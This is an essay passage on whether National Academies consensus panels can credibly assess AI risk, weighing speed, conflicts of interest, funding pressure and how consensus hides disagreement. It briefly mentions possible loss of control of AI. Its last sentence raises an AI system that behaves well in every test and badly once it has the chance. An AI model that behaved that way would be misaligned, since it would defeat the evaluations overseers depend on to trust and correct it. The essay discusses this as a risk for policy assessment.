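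Although their task excluded recommendations, the authors wrote that the baseline level of cybersecurity across society "will need to rise." In the Academies' news release, *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks*, Galvin (2026) changed this to "must rise." Readers could reasonably take that as a recommendation, but it has the backing of only three people. Reviewers of a consensus study would also have asked which agency or company was supposed to raise the baseline.

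Bliss told ASU News that the world now "absolutely" needs assessments like this continuously, and that longer ones have a place too. She argued that continuous rapid assessment is needed because AI is spreading on an unparalleled scale while even the experts often cannot explain precisely why it works. She would like to see the same done for health care, banking and other fields. The Academies are still some way from doing this. In September 2026, Kearney (2026) responded to public worry about the newest models with *How the National Academies Are Informing Discussions of AI Progress and Safety*, which lists the Academies' recent work. The reports it features are the 2025 studies of biology and of the workforce, and the cybersecurity consultation.

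### A yearly report that leaves disagreements open

The International AI Safety Report is a fair comparison because governments agreed to it in the same week as Biden's order, at a November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. Bommasani rated this series of reports the best existing synthesis of the evidence. Yoshua Bengio and his fellow writers published an interim version in May 2024 and the first full report in January 2025, about six weeks before the Academies' study came out. They also covered a much larger subject, the risks of general-purpose AI, including the possibility that people lose control of it. A second full edition followed in February 2026.

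Even a yearly cycle proved too slow. The first full International AI Safety Report covered work up to December 5, 2024. Before it was published, OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3, that were far better than those of earlier models, and the report's chair, Yoshua Bengio, had to add a note at the front. In October and November 2025 the team issued two shorter "Key Updates," explaining that the field moves too quickly for one publication a year.

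Bengio's team can work at this speed partly because it can describe disagreements among experts without having to settle them all. The 2025 edition records that some experts consider a loss of control implausible, some consider it likely, and others think it only modestly likely but severe enough to deserve attention. The participating governments nominate advisers, but the writers decide on the content, and they recommend no specific policies. An Academies committee, by contrast, exists to produce agreement. If asked about loss of control, it would have to reach a joint position, admit that it had none, or persuade the sponsor to ask an easier question.

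The international report is more useful to an official who wants to know what AI can do this year, because a description of the dispute is more helpful than a consensus on last year's models. An official who has to defend a decision needs more than a description of the dispute. "Some experts consider it implausible" can be used to justify almost any policy, and opponents can easily dismiss a rapid consultation by three authors. The slow study has an institution endorsing its recommendations, which matters most for advice that does not go out of date quickly, such as which developments should trigger a response.

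The Academies could have a consensus committee set those triggers and small groups of authors check them every few months. The present rules for rapid consultations would prevent such checks, because the authors cannot issue formal findings. Three authors could describe the bacteriophage result in full, for example, but could not formally find that it had met the 2025 committee's trigger.

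## Are the panels independent, and are their reports believed?

The argument for using the National Academies on AI assumes that people who distrust one another will believe a panel's findings. Critics have long doubted such findings because some panel members have money at stake and the institution depends on the government it advises.

### Members with money at stake

A 2016 consensus study largely cleared genetically engineered crops of causing environmental or safety problems. Sheldon Krimsky of Tufts University and Tim Schwab of the advocacy group Food and Water Watch then investigated the 20 people who wrote it. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported in 2017 that at least six had financial conflicts of interest that the study did not disclose. All six were university researchers whose grants or patentable discoveries suggested links to producers of engineered crops. Krimsky and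 Schwab found no member with significant ties to groups sceptical of the crops. They also noted that the study did not mention donations to the Academies from Monsanto, DuPont and Dow, each of which had reported giving $1 million to $5 million.

The Academies at first called the analysis unfair because it applied stricter measures than their own policy did. Under that policy, they had counted 14 experts with a relevant conflict among the about 5,500 who served on panels in the previous year. Much of the gap between 14 in 5,500 and six in 20 comes from how each side defines a conflict.

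Within weeks the Academies made some concessions. Their reports, and the drafts sent to reviewers, began to name committee members with conflicts of interest, who had previously been named only on the Academies' website. Staff also came under the same disclosure rules as committee members. According to Taylor's *National Academies Revise Conflict of Interest Policy*, the Academies were also reconsidering how large a financial interest must be to count as a conflict, and whether past ties should count. A new policy followed in September 2021. As POGO describes it, members must report relevant ties from the previous five years, but past ties do not disqualify them, and assets worth less than $15,000 do not count. Krimsky and Schwab had wanted to abolish a threshold of $10,000.

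POGO's main example is a drug-pricing study from February 2021 that cost taxpayers $1.2 million. Congress had asked about allegations that companies overcharged for intravenous drugs by selling them in vials that were too large. The committee advised against making the companies give refunds for the wasted portions. The Academies disclosed that two of the committee's 14 members had unavoidable conflicts. POGO found that another seven had current or past financial ties to drug companies that the report did not mention. One was earning $875 an hour as an expert witness for Merck while he served on the committee.

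Neither case shows that industry money changed a finding, and someone who has consulted for a drug company may well have relevant knowledge, such as why vials come in the sizes they do. But readers who learn of the ties from a watchdog have reason to wonder what else the report left out, and a few lines of disclosure in the report would have prevented that.

### Who could sit on an AI panel

The Academies' 2025 committee on AI in biology had 12 members, including Ethan Jackson of Microsoft and Patrick Boyle of Ginkgo Bioworks, whose job had counted as a conflict of interest in 2018. Nobody on the committee worked for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. At its first information-gathering meeting, the committee heard from company scientists, including John Jumper of Google DeepMind and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, and from Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that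 warns of catastrophic risks.

The two studies drew on a small pool of people. Michael Imperiale chaired the 2018 study and co-chaired this one, Boyle served on both committees, and Drew Endy of Stanford reviewed both drafts. Dawn Meyerriecks of the MITRE Corporation, another reviewer in 2025, sat on the Academies' computer science board, one of three boards listed as responsible for the study. Employees of Microsoft and the chipmaker NVIDIA also sit on that board. So although reviewers come from outside the committee, they can already hold other roles at the Academies.

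Conflicts of interest would be harder to avoid on a panel on frontier AI. Microsoft had much less at stake in a study of specialised biological tools than it would have in a study of the models it sells. Employees of the leading AI companies often hold shares worth far more than $15,000, so the rules would bar most of them unless the Academies made exceptions. Professors are easier to appoint, partly because the policy exempts research support that a company awards on merit and without restrictions on the research or its publication. POGO calls this exemption a potentially massive loophole. It would allow a professor to serve even if such a grant from an AI company funded their whole laboratory.

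POGO would exclude anyone who cannot describe a relevant relationship because of a confidentiality agreement. On an AI panel, this rule could exclude some former employees of AI companies, who are among the few people with both inside knowledge and some independence from the companies.

Keeping company scientists as witnesses, as in 2025, is probably the best arrangement available, but the Academies did not require witnesses to disclose their interests when POGO wrote its letter. The drug-pricing report relied extensively on a presentation by a Harvard professor and did not mention that drug companies partly funded the program he led. An AI panel would rely on company witnesses even more, because the companies hold much of the evidence.

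### What the sponsor controls

A sponsor helps write a study's question but cannot edit its findings. The 2025 committee thanked the Defense Department for "guidance in forming the scope for the study." Such guidance is normal, and there is no sign that the department tried to influence the conclusions. Still, the decision to leave general chatbots out of the study probably affected what it could say about AI more than hostile editing would have.

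The sponsor also decides whether to pay for the next study. Federal money made up nearly half of the Academies' revenue in 2024 (Zhang 2026, *Republican Lawmakers Suggest Cutting Off Funding for National Academies*). In 2025 the National Research Council, their operating arm, lost more than 50 federal contracts and cut its staff from 1,200 to 1,000 (Zhang 2026, *Report Shows National Academies Spending Drop as Trump Threatens Funding*). Its total spending, which includes grants and fellowships it passes on, fell 8 percent, from $205 million to $189 million. Spending on its direct work, such as committee meetings and staff pay, fell 14 percent.

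The Academies caution that one year's spending is a poor measure of awards won or lost, because many awards run for several years. They finished 2025 with a $3.6 million surplus, helped by a large increase in members' dues. But Ruth Schwartz Cowan, who co-wrote a history of the National Academy of Sciences, told Zhang that the scale of the cancellations was "unprecedented."

It is harder to know whether the losses have affected what the Academies are willing to study. Randy Schekman, who chairs a current consensus study, said the leadership had "tried to keep a low profile" to avoid antagonising the administration, and that this did not stop the attacks. His is only one account. If he is right, such caution could keep some studies from being proposed, and the rules on independence would not prevent that because they protect a committee only once it exists.

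### A climate study in six weeks

The Academies took a public role in the dispute over greenhouse gases. In July 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to rescind its 2009 "endangerment finding," the conclusion that these gases threaten public health and welfare, on which much federal climate regulation rests. The proposal relied heavily on a new Energy Department report by five researchers known for rejecting mainstream climate science. On August 7 the Academies announced a fast-track review of the evidence, though no agency had asked for one. In briefing slides, they noted that the Clean Air Act requires the EPA to consider their input.

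The National Academies published the study on September 17, 41 days after announcing it and five days before the EPA's deadline for public comments. Two endowment funds of the National Academy of Sciences paid for it. According to the National Academies (2025), the committee considered more than 200 public submissions and concluded that the evidence of current and future harm from human-caused greenhouse gases was "beyond scientific dispute." It also found that the EPA had been right in 2009 and that the evidence had since grown stronger.

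The Academies took some care over who wrote and reviewed their report. Harvey and Waldman (2025) report in *National Academies backstops endangerment finding, risking feud with Trump* that the panel's 16 members included a former consultant to oil and gas companies and a former Chevron fellow, and that one reviewer had led the federal weather and ocean agency under the first Trump administration. The Energy Department did not reveal who had reviewed its own report. On the day the Academies published theirs, a federal judge ruled that the department had broken transparency law in producing its report, though he did not stop the EPA from using it.

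The committee was quick partly because it already had funding, but also because it had very little new material to cover. Several members had recently worked on the United Nations and US national climate assessments, according to Inside Climate News' *Fossil-Fuel Funded GOP Leaders Claim a Renowned Scientific Institution Has 'Potential Conflicts'*, and one of them, Drew Shindell of Duke University, said nobody disagreed about the overall conclusions. An endowment could pay for an AI study just as easily, but a panel on frontier AI would not have decades of settled results to draw on.

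### Why Republicans were not persuaded

James Comer, the Republican chair of the House Oversight Committee, began investigating before the study was published. In the committee's *Comer Investigates the National Academy of Sciences for Undermining the EPA* (2025), he objected that no agency had requested the review, private donors might be behind it, some panel members were partisan, and the short timeline suggested a predetermined result. Leaders of the House Science Committee raised similar concerns in April 2026.

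By the following August, the Academies had given Comer nearly 1,500 pages of documents. In a letter to their new president, Neil Shubin, Comer (2026) argued that the documents showed bias from the start. One of his main claims is wrong. He wrote that the press release announcing the review had already called the evidence "beyond scientific dispute," but his footnote cites the September 17 release, which was issued when the study was finished.

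Other documents are more embarrassing for the Academies. On July 31, 2025, a week before the study's launch, Marcia McNutt, then president of the National Academy of Sciences, wrote to a donor whose family's endowment would help pay for it. She described the Energy Department report as "very biased" and the work of "a handful of climate deniers." In an internal request for funds, the Academies listed the courts among the study's intended audiences and promised a committee without people who had taken strong public positions that could look political. Comer argues that many members had taken such positions. The Academies also kept one scientist off the committee over possible bias and then made her a reviewer.

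None of this makes the findings wrong. McNutt did not write the study, and the major climate assessments had reached the same conclusions. The Academies say they refuse studies with a foregone conclusion, but on a question this settled, almost any competent panel would have given the same answer. Someone who already distrusted the Academies could easily take that as proof of bias.

The study may have had more effect on the EPA than on Congress. The agency completed the repeal in February 2026, but according to *House Republicans target National Academies climate report* (Guillén, 2026), it backed away from attacking the science and relied on legal arguments instead. The Energy Department report had drawn so much other criticism that it is impossible to say how much the Academies' study contributed to this change. Still, the change suggests that an agency that expects to defend a decision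 in court has more reason than a congressman to care about a reviewed study.

### The threat to federal funding

The attempt to cut off the Academies' federal money was mainly a reaction to a different climate text, a chapter in a reference manual that the Academies produce with the Federal Judicial Center, the judiciary's research arm. The center removed the chapter after 27 Republican state attorneys general complained in January 2026 that it favored people suing oil companies. McNutt refused to do the same.

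On May 4, eleven House Republicans asked the administration to investigate whether to suspend or debar the Academies, which would shut them out of federal contracts and grants. Their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Burlison (2026), identifies the Department of Transportation as the Academies' largest federal contributor, with $84 million in 2024. It says that suspension requires "adequate evidence" of serious misconduct and an immediate need to protect the public interest, while debarment generally requires a preponderance of the evidence. Russ Vought, the White House budget director, responded to a post about the letter with "On it." *Trump Proposes Defunding National Academies* (Zhang, 2026) reports that President Trump ordered officials on July 19 to consider both penalties.

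The Academies partly retreated on August 7, when they took the chapter off their website and announced an independent review, expected by the fall, of how they had produced it (Clark 2026, *National Academies backtracks on disputed climate science chapter, will review process*). They said the review did not concern the validity of climate science.

Some of the complaints deserve an answer. Pielke (2026), in *"Behind the Scenes" at the National Academies*, calculates that more than 40 percent of the chapter's text on extreme weather attribution came from a 2020 article. The article's lead author, Michael Burger, also works with a law firm that represents cities suing oil companies. Pielke calls this ghostwriting, which one of the chapter's authors disputes. The Republicans' own letter says the chapter's authors had co-written the article, so they were at least partly reusing their own work.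 Readers should still have been told about Burger.

The pressure also reached a committee that had no role in the manual and was studying how far climate change worsens individual weather disasters. Hiar, Clark and Harvey (2026) report in *Inside the campaign to discredit a key climate science report* that an opposition research firm filed at least nine public records requests with universities where committee members worked, and that two of the 15 members left. One resigned because she feared that conservative groups and the administration would target the panel. An AI committee could lose members the same way, since its volunteers might earn far more by staying on good terms with AI companies.

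The dispute was still open at the end of September. David Robbins, a lawyer quoted in Federal News Network's *A dispute involving the National Academies continues to test the suspension* (2026), said matters get complicated "when the president weighs in with an apparent conclusion." The Academies had a minor embarrassment in November, when they delayed a report on the reliability of the scientific record because some of its references gave authors the wrong first names. By early December there was still no public word of a debarment decision or the outcome of the promised review.

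A penalty for one study would affect all of them, so the Academies could lose a Defense Department contract on AI because of a dispute about a climate chapter. Private money avoids that danger, but Republicans objected to the donors behind both climate studies, and a donor to an AI study would quite likely have made a fortune in technology. Nobody knows yet whether a report on AI risk would divide the parties as climate does, but it would certainly attract well-funded opponents if it recommended costly rules.

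### A report without a panel

The State Department tried a simpler method in November 2022, when it commissioned a report on the dangers of advanced AI from Gladstone AI, a four-person company that briefs officials on the subject, under a contract worth $250,000. Billy Perrigo reported in TIME in March 2024 that the three authors spoke to more than 200 officials, experts and employees of AI companies. They delivered the report in February 2024, about 15 months after it was commissioned, so the work was hardly faster than the Academies' 2025 study.

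Gladstone warned that advanced AI could, in the worst case, threaten human extinction. It proposed that Congress outlaw training AI models using more than a certain amount of computing power, and that the government urgently consider banning publication of the inner workings of powerful models. The report carried a disclaimer that it did not reflect the department's views. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told TIME that the government was extremely unlikely to adopt the limit on computing power.

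Reviewers at the Academies would have improved parts of Gladstone's report. CNN reported that Gladstone had collected private estimates from employees of leading AI companies of the chance that AI would cause global and irreversible harm during 2024, and that these ranged from 4 to 20 percent. Gladstone acknowledged that the figures were informal and probably biased, but a reviewer would have asked who gave them and how Gladstone chose whom to ask. But those employees might have said nothing to an Academies committee, because its hearings are public and its files are open.

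A panel with a reviewed report could have answered critics who objected to anonymous sources or to a tiny firm with a business in AI briefings. It would have done little to persuade those who objected to the proposals themselves. Someone who thinks open models are good for science and competition will not accept a ban because 15 professors recommend it. A panel would also have been much less likely to recommend a ban.

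### What agreement can hide

Richard Shiffrin, a psychologist at Indiana University, told the Chronicle of Higher Education that scientists' most common complaint about the Academies is that the panels are "too careful." This fault is tolerable for most subjects, but it is more serious when most panel members consider a danger very unlikely and a few consider it quite possible.

Suppose a committee of 15 estimates the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe within ten years. Twelve members put it at 0.1 percent and three put it at 20 percent. The median is 0.1 percent, but the average is about 4 percent, some 40 times higher. A government might reasonably ignore a 0.1 percent risk, but it could hardly ignore a 4 percent one. Yet all 15 members could sign a sentence calling a catastrophe "unlikely," and readers would not learn how far apart they were.

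Defenders of consensus can reply that the average is no more trustworthy, because three people with a strange theory can move it. Making members argue until they agree can show whether the minority has evidence, and members who still disagree can publish a dissent. The process can fail when an official picks a panel from one side of a dispute, as happened with the Energy Department's five authors.

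People outside the committee have no such right. *Credible Climate Planning* criticises the greenhouse-gas study for citing no contrarian research and for mentioning the Energy Department report without discussing its content. The omission probably did not harm the conclusions, but a page explaining why the committee rejected the contrarians' arguments would have helped readers who had heard them. The case for such a page is much stronger in AI, because some of the field's most respected scientists expect disaster. The International AI Safety Report sets out their disagreement with their colleagues.

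A consensus committee could do something similar by printing the range of its members' estimates next to the agreed text. The wide bars in the 2018 study were a rough version of this. The if-then approach of 2025 is another way to handle disagreement, since members who put a risk at 0.1 percent and members who put it at 20 percent may still agree on which test result would change their minds. This approach is less useful for an AI system that behaves well in every test and badly once it has the chance, because there might be no warning sign for the committee to name.
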